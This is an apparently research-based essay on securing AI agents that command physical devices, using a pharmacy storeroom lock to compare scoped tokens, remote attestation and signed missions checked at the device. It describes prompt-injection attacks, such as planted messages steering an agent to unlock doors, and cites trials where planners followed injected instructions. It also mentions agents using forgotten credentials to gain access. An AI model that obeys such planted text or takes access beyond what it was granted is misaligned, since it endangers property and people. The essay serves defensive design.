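A company could also refuse to let agents delegate, an approach Karp (2026) rejects in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*. Karp is a long-standing advocate of "capability security", in which a program acts by presenting a specific permission that it can pass on in whole or in part. One practical reason to agree with him is that an agent that needs help and can't delegate can still share its key, and then every command in the lock's log appears to come from the same agent. SpruceID (2026), an identity-software company,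 made a compatible recommendation to NIST that an agent have a lasting identity, which leads back through the chain of delegation to a responsible legal person, and separate permissions that last for one task or session.

Tokens also travel inside a single service. When the lock manufacturer's cloud receives a command, several internal programs may handle it in turn, and an attacker might find the token in one program's log or crash report. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the service exchange the original token, when the command arrives, for a transaction token that is valid only for that request and its details. An attacker who found a transaction token for the storeroom could not use it on another door.

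The courier and the pharmacy probably have different authorization servers, and the lock accepts tokens only from the pharmacy's. In the scheme Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the agent exchanges its token at the courier's server for a signed grant addressed to the pharmacy's server. The pharmacy's server checks the grant, applies its own rules and issues a token for the lock, so the lock never has to evaluate anything from the courier's server.

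Someone must first set up the pharmacy's server to trust the courier's. A simpler variant relies on one login service that both servers already trust, but that is typical of a single enterprise with many online applications, not of a pharmacy and a courier. An independent pharmacy that deals with six couriers must maintain six trust relationships or pay someone to do it. In a review of comments to NIST on agent security, Technology Policy Institute (2026) says that compliance costs generally fall harder on smaller firms.

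### Why the model gets no keys and the agent's window doesn't count

The first of two AIMS rules specific to agents keeps all credentials away from the language model, so that planted text can't make it disclose them. Kasselman and colleagues also want to stop the model from using or exposing them on its own. Ordinary code in the agent therefore attaches the token after the model has finished.

The rule protects the token, but planted text can still get the door unlocked by making the model request "unlock", because the agent's code will attach a valid token to that request. People can also defeat the rule. Some agent software lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that an agent may use this feature to ask for a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warns developers not to collect sensitive information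 that way.

The second rule is that a click in the agent's own window is not authorization. Many agents pause before a sensitive step and ask, for example, "Open the storeroom? Yes/No". Kasselman and colleagues allow such prompts but require the agent to turn the answer into a grant from the authorization server before it acts, and the server makes the final decision.

The agent's software writes the question, displays it and reports the answer. If an attacker controls that software, it may show the user "Confirm delivery time?" while the agent asks the lock to open the door, or it may show nothing at all. The lock receives the same command as it would if the user had approved it. The lock can at least verify a token from the authorization server.

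Kasselman and colleagues suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, for approvals outside the agent's window. The agent asks the authorization server for permission, and the server notifies the pharmacist, who approves or refuses by phone notification. The agent receives a token only after approval and has no contact with the phone. But CIBA lets the agent supply a short message for the pharmacist to read, so a careful server would also display the door, the action and the time in its own words. Kasselman and colleagues add that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval arises halfway through a task, and that someone may have to design a better procedure.

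Approval on a separate device also depends on how carefully people check each request. Attackers already flood people with login notifications until they tap "approve", and NIST expects people to develop the same habit if agents ask for approval too often. At the pharmacy, one notification could be enough to let a thief in. The pharmacist expects a delivery at about 14:05 and would naturally approve a request to open the storeroom for the courier, not knowing that a thief's message prompted it.

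### Are scopes too coarse for physical acts?

A scope is a plain string such as "unlock", with no room number, limit on repetitions or reason for the action. The token in the table would let the agent open the storeroom forty times before 14:10. The problem is worse for a robot arm, because "move" covers both placing an object gently and hitting something.

The objection is right about plain scopes, but OAuth has had an answer since 2023. Rich Authorization Requests replace the string with a structured description, and NIST points to them as the response to coarse permissions. The courier's agent could ask for this:

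```
{
  "type": "door_access",
  "locations": ["storeroom.pharmacy.example"],
  "actions": ["unlock"],
  "max_openings": 1,
  "delivery": "4471"
}
```

The pharmacist sees these details on the approval page, and the server puts them in the token. But the standard defines only a few general fields, such as the locations and actions here. Someone has to define "max_openings", and the lock's firmware has to count the openings. A courier that serves three brands of lock may have to use three vocabularies. The pharmacist can also approve a limit that the lock doesn't enforce, unless the lock is built to reject descriptions it doesn't recognize.

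More detailed permissions still leave two problems with physical devices. First, an expiry time limits when the agent may send a command, not how long the result lasts. If the agent unlocks the door at 14:09 and nothing locks it again, the door is still unlocked at 14:30, long after the token expired. The lock needs its own rule, such as relocking after thirty seconds. Second, some conditions depend on the surroundings. A token can easily include the condition "only while the driver is at the door", but the lock needs a camera, badge reader or other source of information to apply it.

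### Consent to tasks nobody has listed yet

OAuth's designers had in mind programs with a known purpose, such as a photo-printing site that asks for someone's photos. The person can guess what the site will do with them. But an agent receives a goal and works out the steps later. NIST describes agents that try several routes to a goal and use unexpected tools or data. It says that even under strict limits, agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. A commenter on the post objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

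The standards don't cover how a task is translated into permissions, which is where this problem begins. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission and note that people usually state it in ordinary language. Someone or something then has to translate "get the delivery into the storeroom" into "unlock, this door, 14:00 to 14:10". Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to do this before the agent requests access, but they place the method outside the scope of their work. If the language model does the planning, it drafts the request for its own permissions. The remaining safeguard is the authorization server's policy or a person reading the approval page.

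Whoever sets up the system must choose between two risks. A broad permission at the start covers steps nobody has thought about, while a narrow permission for each step produces the stream of notifications that people learn to approve without reading. The choice is easy for the storeroom because the pharmacist can state in advance that a delivery involves one door and ten minutes. It would be much harder for an agent that runs a laboratory for a week. NIST mentions a compromise in which a person approves a "flight plan" of the agent's actions before it starts. The plan limits the agent only if something other than the agent checks its actions against the plan.

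### How much of this is finished

Some of the standards this view relies on are new and unfinished. OAuth itself, the signed token format, token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests are complete, but WIMSE's identifiers and credentials, which AIMS relies on to name agents, are still in development. API Evangelist, a site that follows standards for software interfaces, counts eight revisions of WIMSE's architecture document since April 2024 and no finished standard from the group. It also says the group's remit covers only the identity of running software, not of the people behind it or the supply chain that produced it.

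The WIMSE working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and now develops it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but the group can still change any rule in it, including the two about models and clicks.

The fragmentation that Kasselman and colleagues complain about has continued. *On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, an OAuth proposal from 2025, would add new fields so that the approval page names the agent separately from the application it runs in. AIMS uses the existing "client_id" instead. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), and a threat-modelling team submitted the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). The FIDO Alliance, which developed passkeys, is in the early stages of developing credentials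 that would tie an agent to its user. A lock manufacturer that picks one of the new proposals today may have to replace it within the lifetime of the lock.

NIST could help settle this, but it is still gathering opinions. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as what companies use agents for and what the core characteristics of their designs are. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), an August post that drew on them. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October, and its title uses the same term as AIMS. The project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still invites comments on whether to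 build a demonstration.

The evidence for the permission view comes mostly from OAuth's long use with other software. Neither AIMS nor the August post reports a trial in which agents with narrow tokens did less harm than agents without them, although a token that opens one door for ten minutes clearly limits the harm an agent can do with it. A pharmacy and a courier that know each other could set up the storeroom today with the finished parts: a certificate for the agent, a token for one door, and a lock that checks both. They would have to agree privately on the agent's name and on what "one opening" means. A courier that wants its agent to be understood at any pharmacy in the country has to wait until the remaining parts are finished.

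## The view that the agent must prove what software it runs

A token that is valid for one door and ten minutes limits what a thief can do with it, but the lock accepts the token from any program that can use the agent's key. After the noon break-in at the courier's server, the intruder's program can use that key, so it can request a token in the agent's name, sign the handshake with the key and send "unlock" at 14:03.

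Supporters of remote attestation conclude that the lock needs evidence of what software the agent runs, as well as its name. This argument motivates SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport), an IETF working group that wants to build attestation into TLS. Its contributors include Mihalcea, of the chip designer Arm, and engineers from Nokia, Linaro and China Mobile. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture*, by four contributors (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), outlines a design that would let a receiver decide partly on what the sender is, such as a server with a certain kind of protected processor in a known data centre.

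Supporters of the permission view can reply that the lock needn't check the agent's software itself. The service that issues the agent's certificate can inspect the software first, as Kasselman and colleagues allow. But Mihalcea notes that such evidence reflects the machine's state only at the time of the inspection. If the service inspected the agent at 11:00 and the certificate lasts until 15:00, the certificate would still be valid after the noon break-in. So the disagreement is mostly about how old an inspection may be when the lock acts on a command.

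The case for requiring this proof is strongest where the courier rents its server, as it probably does. A customer of an ordinary cloud service relies on all of the hosting company's software and on everyone who operates it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one technology for shielding a rented machine, lists what the customer relies on instead: AMD's manufacturing, keys and firmware, standard cryptography, and the hosting company's commitment not to attack the chip physically. If those assumptions hold, shielded memory stops an administrator at the hosting company from altering the agent's program in memory, which neither narrow tokens nor short-lived certificates can do.

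Much of the advocacy comes from companies with a commercial interest. Arm licenses processor designs with these protections, and Microsoft rents out machines that have them. DigiCert, which issues certificates, also sells a service that checks attestation evidence. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, its product chief, Trzupek, assigns that checking role to DigiCert and says the problem itself defined the assignment. Customers are interested but mostly still experimenting. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites an industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% had such technology in production and 57% were piloting or testing it.

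### Measured start-up

Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation among three main roles. The attester, here the courier's server, is the machine that has to prove its state. The verifier is a service that judges the evidence. The relying party, here the lock, uses the verifier's judgement to decide what to allow.

The agent's program can't simply report its own hash, because the intruder's program would report the hash of the program it replaced. Something that started earlier has to take the measurement. In a measured start-up, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel hashes the agent's program. Many computers store the results in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

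R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Each new value depends on every component measured so far. The intruder's program produces a different value when it loads, and it can then restore the old one only by finding an input that gives a chosen hash or by restarting the machine with the approved software.

A trusted execution environment shortens the chain because the processor or its firmware hashes the initial contents of the protected area and signs the result, without involving the hosting company's operating system. The area can be a piece of one program, as with Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine, as with AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Forough and colleagues find SGX better suited to guarding small, sensitive parts, such as keys, because its protected memory is limited. A virtual machine holds an entire agent with little rewriting,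 but the customer then has to trust all the software inside it.

### From evidence to a result the lock can read

For the storeroom, the exchange could go like this:

1. At 13:55 the agent's machine contacts the verifier, which replies with a nonce.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the public key the agent uses in its TLS handshakes. This report is the evidence.
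3. The verifier checks the signature with a certificate from the processor's manufacturer, which vouches that its chips measure and sign correctly. Birkholz and colleagues call this an endorsement.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of approved software that the courier or the software's publisher supplied earlier.
5. If they match, the verifier signs an attestation result. It might state that the holder of this key runs version 4.2 of the delivery agent, and that the result expires at 14:10.
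6. The agent connects to the lock and presents the result. The lock checks the verifier's signature, confirms that the key in the result is the one that signed the handshake, and applies the pharmacist's rule about which results are good enough.

The key in step 2 ties the report to one agent's connections. Without it, the intruder could present a healthy machine's report. Relay attacks exploit designs where this link is missing or weak.

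The lock needs to store only the verifier's public key. Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM each have their own evidence format, and the verifier handles all of them. The verifier's result can be a yes or no, or a list of facts that the lock compares with its own rules.

How much the check proves depends largely on who supplies the reference values. If the courier supplies them for its own agent, the lock can confirm only that the agent is running software the courier approved. That catches the intruder but not a careless program that the courier approved itself. A pharmacist who wants more assurance needs an outside reviewer to examine every release before the courier installs it, or the door will stay shut. Trzupek also points out that the industry has no standard format for the reference values of model weights and adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model).

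### Passport or background check

The steps above follow what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, in which the agent obtains a result from the verifier in advance and shows it to the lock, as a traveller shows a passport. In their background-check model, the agent gives the lock its raw evidence, and the lock forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer, as an employer checks a reference.

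| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the verifier | The agent, beforehand | The lock, during the request |
| If the verifier is unreachable at 14:03 | The lock can use an unexpired result | The lock gets no answer |
| Typical age of the evidence | Minutes or hours | Seconds |
| What the verifier learns | That the agent wants a result | Which lock the agent is contacting, and when |

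The lock doesn't have to interpret evidence in either arrangement, since under a background check it only passes the evidence on. It must still read the result, and code for reading another format takes up memory and gives attackers something else to exploit. Birkholz and colleagues therefore suggest encoding the result in a format the device already handles. If the lock reads compact signed tokens for permissions, the result can be another such token. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, an individual IETF proposal, defines token fields for a model's parameters, the origin of its training data and its rules on data access.

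Mihalcea considers the background check essential when a receiver needs the freshest possible evidence, and the passport better when the verifier may be unreachable. The passport clearly suits a battery-powered lock that sits behind a steel door and has an unreliable radio link. However, the lock then cannot detect tampering with the agent's machine between 13:55 and 14:03.

The pharmacy could also combine the models. Its authorization server has mains power and a reliable connection, so it can run the background check just before it issues the access token. The lock would then check the token as usual and need no attestation code. This looks like the most practical choice for existing locks, though it works only if the server issues tokens shortly before use.

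### What a measurement can cover

A hash is useful to the verifier only if somebody approved the same data beforehand. The parts of an agent differ in this respect:

| Part of the agent | When it changes | What the verifier can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Program and guardrail | With each release | The hash of the approved release |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | When the operator edits it | The hash of the approved text |
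| Tools | When somebody adds or updates one | The hashes of a fixed list |
| Model weights | When the operator switches models | The hash of the approved weights, if the model runs on the measured machine |
| Conversation | With every message | Nothing approved in advance |
| Long-term memory | During or after a task | Nothing approved in advance |

A machine can easily hash the conversation, but nobody could have approved the hash of a dispatch message that didn't exist yet. The hash therefore doesn't help determine whether the lock should accept a command, though an investigator can use it afterwards to establish what the agent had read.

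*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that checks three of these parts before each time an agent runs. It compares the model and tools with those on record, compares the system prompt's SHA-256 hash with a stored one, and refuses to start the agent if anything differs. The simulation has no host machine to measure and produces no signed reports, so it tests the order of the checks but not whether they would resist an intruder who controls the server. It also doesn't check agents in other organisations that later receive the request.

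Tools are a borderline case. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, suggest fixing an agent's tools when a session starts and including them in the first measurement, which would show that nobody had altered them and that the agent had no others. They warn that an agent could still do harm by combining individually harmless tools, for instance to smuggle data out. Their broader objection is that proving which code an agent runs doesn't prove how it will behave, because the code doesn't determine the behaviour.

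*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to close this gap for agents on supercomputers by changing what the system attests. Its design, AEGIS, checks whether an agent's observed actions fit constraints derived from the job the agent was authorized to do. That would be more informative than a hash of the code, but it requires a usable description of the job, which the third view also requires.

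Measurement also doesn't show where a component came from. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* separates evidence about the running machine from provenance, the record of who built the weights, tool descriptions and reference documents, and how they were built. Either kind of evidence alone leaves a gap, because an attacker can compromise just the machine or just the weights. Forough and colleagues point out that if an attacker corrupts a model during training, before anyone records its approved hash, the model will pass every later check.

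### Proof-of-Guardrail

A courier may not want to reveal its prompts and code to a verifier. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep them private by proving only that a guardrail is running. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules. Users normally have only the developer's word that one is running.

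In this system, the guardrail g is public and the agent A stays secret. The developer puts g inside a public wrapper program f and loads f into a TEE, which records its hash, m. Only then does f load the private agent, and everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through f. When a user sends a request x and the agent produces a response r, f computes

d = Hash(x, r)

and the TEE signs a document that contains m and d. The user works out the expected m from the published code, recomputes d from the two messages, and checks the signature with the TEE provider's public key. If everything matches, the stated guardrail program handled this response. At the storeroom, r could be the unlock command, and the public guardrail could block any unlock request that lacks a delivery number.

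The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change. Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE, and the paper reports an average of 34%. Producing the signed document added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave keeps the guardrail and its operating system in memory. A driver at a door wouldn't notice a 100-millisecond delay, and a courier could probably afford 19 cents an hour spread over many deliveries.

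Jin and colleagues stress that this does not prove safety. One guardrail in their tests, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can study it and craft outputs that get past it. The private agent also poses a risk because the TEE never measures it. If the wrapper has a flaw, the agent might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, with no executable code. The proof covers only what runs inside the enclave, so it can show which outside model service the wrapper contacted but not which model answered.

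### Omega's attested identity

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that covers far more of the agent. Forough and colleagues rank it among the more complete attempts at a protected environment for agents. Omega puts the agents in one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor and runs the model on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with its own protected memory. Each agent has a sandbox, called a "trustlet". When an agent calls a tool, a component outside the sandbox checks the call against a written policy before letting it through. The policy can cap the number of calls, so the courier could limit its agent to one "unlock" per delivery.

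Omega combines measurements of the platform, the graphics processor, the agent's code, the model, its adapters and the policy into a single attested identity. A verifier could use this identity to tell the courier's approved agent from the same program running a cheaper model.

Measuring all this for every command would be slow. In the team's tests, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, so the driver would wait about 25 seconds at the door. Omega therefore measures these parts once and keeps the results in protected memory. For each later request, it measures only the new input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

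The Omega team also analysed the protocol with Tamarin, an automated prover. The analysis established that if a user's check succeeds, a genuine Omega system computed the result and the attacker learned neither the request nor the answer. The proof assumes that the processors' own reports are sound. The prototype lacks the design's hardware barrier between the agents and the trusted components, and the team tested it without measured start-up. The experiments therefore give a fair idea of Omega's speed but do not test whether its isolation would withstand an attack.

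Forough and colleagues conclude that Omega only partly solves the problems of keeping evidence fresh and tracing a result through a long chain of delegation. If the courier's agent hands the last step to a van tracker on another company's server, Omega's evidence doesn't establish the state of that server. Omega would also need adapting for a lock, because it sends its report to the user with the finished result, and a lock needs the report before it moves the bolt.

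### Fresh evidence before a high-impact command

The courier's agent might keep one connection to the lock open all day. Its model, tools and policies can change in that time, so Jiang and Wang would require that the lock be able to get fresh evidence of all three, and of the platform, before a high-impact operation, preferably without a new handshake.

Suppose the agent connects at 08:00 and reads the lock's battery level every hour. The lock answers these requests without asking for evidence. At 14:03 the agent sends "unlock". The lock holds the command and sends a nonce, and the agent's machine returns new evidence containing the nonce and a value derived from this connection, which Ritz and colleagues call an attestation binder. The binder is derived from a value that nobody can know before the connection begins, so evidence prepared for another connection fails. The lock opens once the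 verifier approves the evidence.

The device's owner has to decide which operations count as high-impact. This is easy for a lock but harder for a laboratory instrument, where a temperature change that looks routine can ruin a sample or start a fire. Mihalcea also allows for checks at regular intervals, but concedes that neither kind of check removes the gap between the check and the act. Microsoft applies the idea to keys and data by giving the agent a kind of lease on them, which ends when new evidence no longer matches the approved state.

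With physical equipment, the response to a failed check can cause harm. Trzupek gives the example of a hospital MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. Cutting off the model at the first sign of tampering could endanger a patient inside the scanner, though it might suit an office system. He proposes checking at start-up, when the system releases the model's decryption key, and between procedures, with a safe fallback if a check fails. A robot arm needs similar treatment because it may be holding a load when its agent's evidence expires.

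A lock manufacturer has no finished standard to follow for any of this. According to its founding announcement, the SEAT group aims to produce a TLS extension that supports attestation by either side or both. By autumn 2026 the group had adopted the use-case document by Mihalcea and colleagues, but the proposed protocols were still individual submissions, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page.

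### When the device has to prove itself first

Mihalcea proposes that an industrial controller should have to prove its integrity before it receives a critical command. This reverses the roles, making the controller the attester and the operator the relying party. Without this check, a controller with altered firmware could receive a command to close a valve, open it instead, and report that the valve was closed.

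At the storeroom, the agent's ordinary code would send the lock a nonce. A security chip in the lock would sign the nonce together with the firmware measurements taken at start-up, and the agent would send "unlock" only if a verifier approved them. The lock would need secure storage for the measurements and a signing key, which many installed devices lack.

Hospitals have the same problem with older scanners, which may have regulatory clearance only in a fixed configuration and are hard to take out of service. Trzupek proposes using the scanner's TPM, if it has one, to record its measurements once in a known-good state and treat those as the reference values. This works only if the scanner is clean at that time. For a scanner without a TPM, he would derive a weaker proof from its factory certificate, though he concedes in his slides that this shows only the state of its files. The evidence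 also allows the model's developer to release the decryption key only to a scanner that passes, and a regulator to compare the model's hash with that of the version it cleared.

If both sides want evidence, one has to disclose its own first. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence can reveal a device's firmware version, which helps an attacker choose an exploit. The lock should therefore complete mutual TLS before it discloses anything, and answer only agents whose names it recognises. The lock's evidence covers only its firmware, so if the bolt sensor has jammed, a lock with sound software can still report that an open door is locked.

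## The view that the device should check every command and trust no agent

Suppose the courier's agent reads the thief's message about a driver waiting at the storeroom and, a moment later, at 14:05, issues a command because of it. The agent presents a valid token and genuine, fresh evidence that its software matches the approved release, even though the command originated with the thief.

Supporters of the third view want a small program close to the lock's actuator to compare each command with what a person signed, without judging the agent. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to payments and database changes. The model proposes an action, and ordinary code approves or rejects it, always giving the same answer for the same inputs.

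The main advantage is that the lock needs little information about the agent, so the courier can switch models every week or buy its agent from a company the pharmacist has never heard of. A hijacked agent, a substituted model or a programming error can affect the lock only through the commands it receives, and the lock refuses any command that the pharmacist's list doesn't cover. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a design in which a program outside the model checks every tool call, so even a fully hijacked agent can use only the narrow permission it holds.

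The permission view is similar to this one when a lock enforces a detailed token, such as one that allows only one opening. But under the third view, the person signs the values directly instead of approving a request that an authorization server turns into a token. The checking program also examines the state of the door and the source of each value in the command.

### From capability lists to signed missions

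The idea dates from the 1960s, when several people's programs began to share one computer and the operating system had to keep each program out of the others' data. Dennis and Van Horn (1965), in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, gave every running computation a list of "capabilities". Each entry pointed to one object, such as a block of memory, and stated what the computation could do with it, for instance read it but not write to it. The computation referred to a block of memory by the position of its entry in the list, so it could not refer to a block that wasn't listed.

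*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that its holder may use the object it names. It contrasted this with an access control list, which an object keeps of everyone who may use it. When a courier serves hundreds of pharmacies and every lock lists its agent's name, a planted message can get the agent to open any of the doors. An agent that instead receives one ticket per delivery can open only the doors it has tickets for.

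A program in 1965 couldn't forge a capability because the operating system kept the list of capabilities. Between a pharmacist's phone and a lock, a digital signature prevents forgery instead. The third view also follows the tutorial's design advice to check every access, refuse by default, and keep the mechanism small enough for people to inspect line by line.

### What the pharmacist signs

Chepuri and Srivastava apply this approach to robots in AuthGuard-R. The operator describes a task in ordinary language, and a "mission compiler" turns the description into fixed fields, possibly with a language model's help. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the compiler has to ask. The operator then reads the fields and signs them. For the pharmacy, the result might look like this:

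| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Mission | delivery-4471 |
| Device | storeroom.pharmacy.example |
| Issuer | pharmacist-17 |
| Task in words | "Let the courier bring in today's delivery" |
| Actions | unlock |
| Objects and places | storeroom door |
| Limits | one opening, 30 seconds |
| Conditions | not before 14:00; the badge reader shows a courier's badge |
| Expiry | 14:10 |
| Nonce | a fresh random value |
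| Approvals needed | one |
| Version | 1 |

The pharmacist's device computes the signature σ from the mission M:

σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

Encode writes the mission as one fixed sequence of bytes, so two programs can't read the same signed string as different missions. The tag is a constant that marks the data as a mission, so a signature the pharmacist made for another purpose can't pass as permission to open a door. The signature also covers a sentence describing the task, but the checking program ignores that sentence and uses only the other fields.

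The mission names one device. That device checks the name against its own stored identity, because an attacker could change a name sent over the network. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a small service robot and an industrial arm may both accept a "move object" command, and permission for one shouldn't transfer to the other. The device also keeps a register of missions and refuses any that has been completed or revoked, even if its signature is still valid. If the delivery moves to another door, the pharmacist has to sign a new version of the mission.

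Other designs put further limits in the signed permission, such as the call budgets and redelegation limits in *AGENTCAP* (2026). For hardware too simple to check signatures, *Device Context Protocol* (2026) moves the checks to a bridge in front of the device.

None of the mission's fields identifies the agent. That works for a robot whose planner and checking program are parts of one system. But a networked lock should still authenticate the sender, because anyone who had a copy of the mission and met its conditions could use the one opening it permits.

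### Three commands at the storeroom

Before it checks a command, AuthGuard-R converts the model's output into a standard form with an action, an object, places, numbers, a tool and a source for each value. It rejects a command with a missing or ambiguous field instead of guessing. All the checks then have to pass. Suppose that each of these commands is the first to arrive under the pharmacist's mission:

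| Command | What the lock finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03, unlock the storeroom for a driver who has just scanned a badge | Every field matches and the conditions hold | The door opens |
| 14:04, unlock the dispensary, because a message said the storeroom was full | The mission names a different lock | The door stays shut |
| 14:05, unlock the storeroom, because the thief's message said the driver was waiting | The door and time match, but nobody has scanned a badge | The door stays shut |

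The third result depends entirely on the badge condition, and a thief who has stolen a driver's badge still gets in.

### Labels that record where a value came from

The badge condition would be useless if the agent could satisfy it by sending "driver present: yes". AuthGuard-R prevents this with provenance labels, which record where each value entered the system. The possible labels are operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory and model. A policy lists which sources may affect each field. For example, only an operator or supervisor can set the destination, while a trusted sensor can update the robot's position. Text in a camera image may influence the model's plan but can't change the mission.

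Chepuri and Srivastava label individual values because one prompt can mix a signed mission with a stranger's text, and a single trust score for the whole prompt wouldn't distinguish the two. A label doesn't show that a value is true. Even if the sign closing Station 101 is accurate, the robot has to wait for a signed change. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) likewise say that a document can supply facts for a decision without gaining the authority to approve anything.

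*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, an earlier version of this approach for software agents. One model plans from the user's request, and a second model reads untrusted material but has no access to tools. An interpreter tracks where data came from and checks it before each tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on software agents.

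An agent can lose the label marking a stranger's email as untrusted when it summarises the email, saves the summary and later reads it back as its own note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) prevents this by fixing the label when the agent stores a value and treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted, including the results of trusted tools. This rule is strict, since even an accurate and harmless summary of untrusted text stays untrusted.

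In the pharmacy case, the agent runs on another company's server. A label from that server is only as reliable as the server, so the lock should rely on its own badge reader and the signed mission. The source of a value could also sign it. In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), each service signs its answer together with a description of the computation that produced it. A bank can then check that a transfer amount follows from the balance another bank reported, even if the agent carrying the figures is compromised. The pharmacy's ordering system could sign a delivery number in the same way.

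### Why a safe action may still be unauthorized

AuthGuard-R has two gates, one for authorization and one for safety. An action a runs in state s at time t only if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M allows in state s at time t. It contains "unlock" at 14:03 and becomes empty once the door has opened, because the pharmacist allowed only one opening. S is the safety gate's answer, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe.

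Many unauthorized actions are physically harmless, so speed and collision limits won't stop them. A robot arm can gently pick up the wrong container, and a delivery robot can switch on its camera in a private office. Chepuri and Srivastava call an attack that exploits this gap "safety-compliant mission hijacking".

An authorized action can also be dangerous. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that someone has told to drive to a pallet. Its stopping distance is

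d = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

where v is its speed, τ the delay before it reacts and a its braking deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres. If an obstruction means that the robot can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it has to slow down or stop, whoever signed the order.

A review by Or, founder of the company STATE16, covered eleven lines of research, from robot simulators to control theory, and found that none alone supplied a complete check between a model's proposal and the machine's movement. For instance, control theory has good tools for keeping a robot within known limits, but they don't determine whether the site's rules permit the movement.

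A device needs a fallback for when its gate blocks a command. AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary actions if a check fails or the checking program crashes, but a separate narrow policy can let the robot halt, stop applying a dangerous force or return to a safe position. Chen's system replaces a blocked action with a milder one, such as preparing a draft for a person to approve. A lock could stay shut and notify the pharmacist.

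### What the attack trials found

Chepuri and Srivastava tested a prototype of about 1,800 lines of Python. They began with eleven hand-built attacks, including a replayed mission, a mission for another robot and a high-risk action without enough approvals. All eleven succeeded with no defence and with the safety gate alone, but none succeeded with both gates. All seven legitimate actions in the same test still passed with both gates on. The researchers had designed the attacks to satisfy the safety gate, so these results show that safe but unauthorized actions exist but don't measure how common they are.

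The next trials used two language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B. Each planner received a task along with a planted instruction, such as text on a printed note or words in a speech transcript. In the fixed trials the researchers used prepared wording and made it more insistent over up to three rounds. In the adaptive trials a second copy of the same model read the planner's last reply and rewrote the instruction. They ran ten trials for each kind of change, 240 in all. The table gives the number in which the planner followed the planted instruction:

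| Planted change | Claude, fixed | Claude, adaptive | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Unapproved tool or sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Untrusted text posing as an order | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Larger area | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Excess speed, force or similar | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Total out of 60 | 11 | 12 | 50 | 36 |

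The planners followed the planted instruction in 109 trials, and the authorization gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. In the other 131 trials, the gate had no unauthorized action to reject, and the researchers don't count those as successes.

The difference between the planners is the best evidence for the third view. With the fixed wording, Claude followed 18% of the planted instructions and Qwen followed 83%. If a courier changed models without telling anyone, the lock could therefore receive several times as many bad commands. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger planner might resist planted instructions more often, but the gate makes the same comparison whichever model produced the command.

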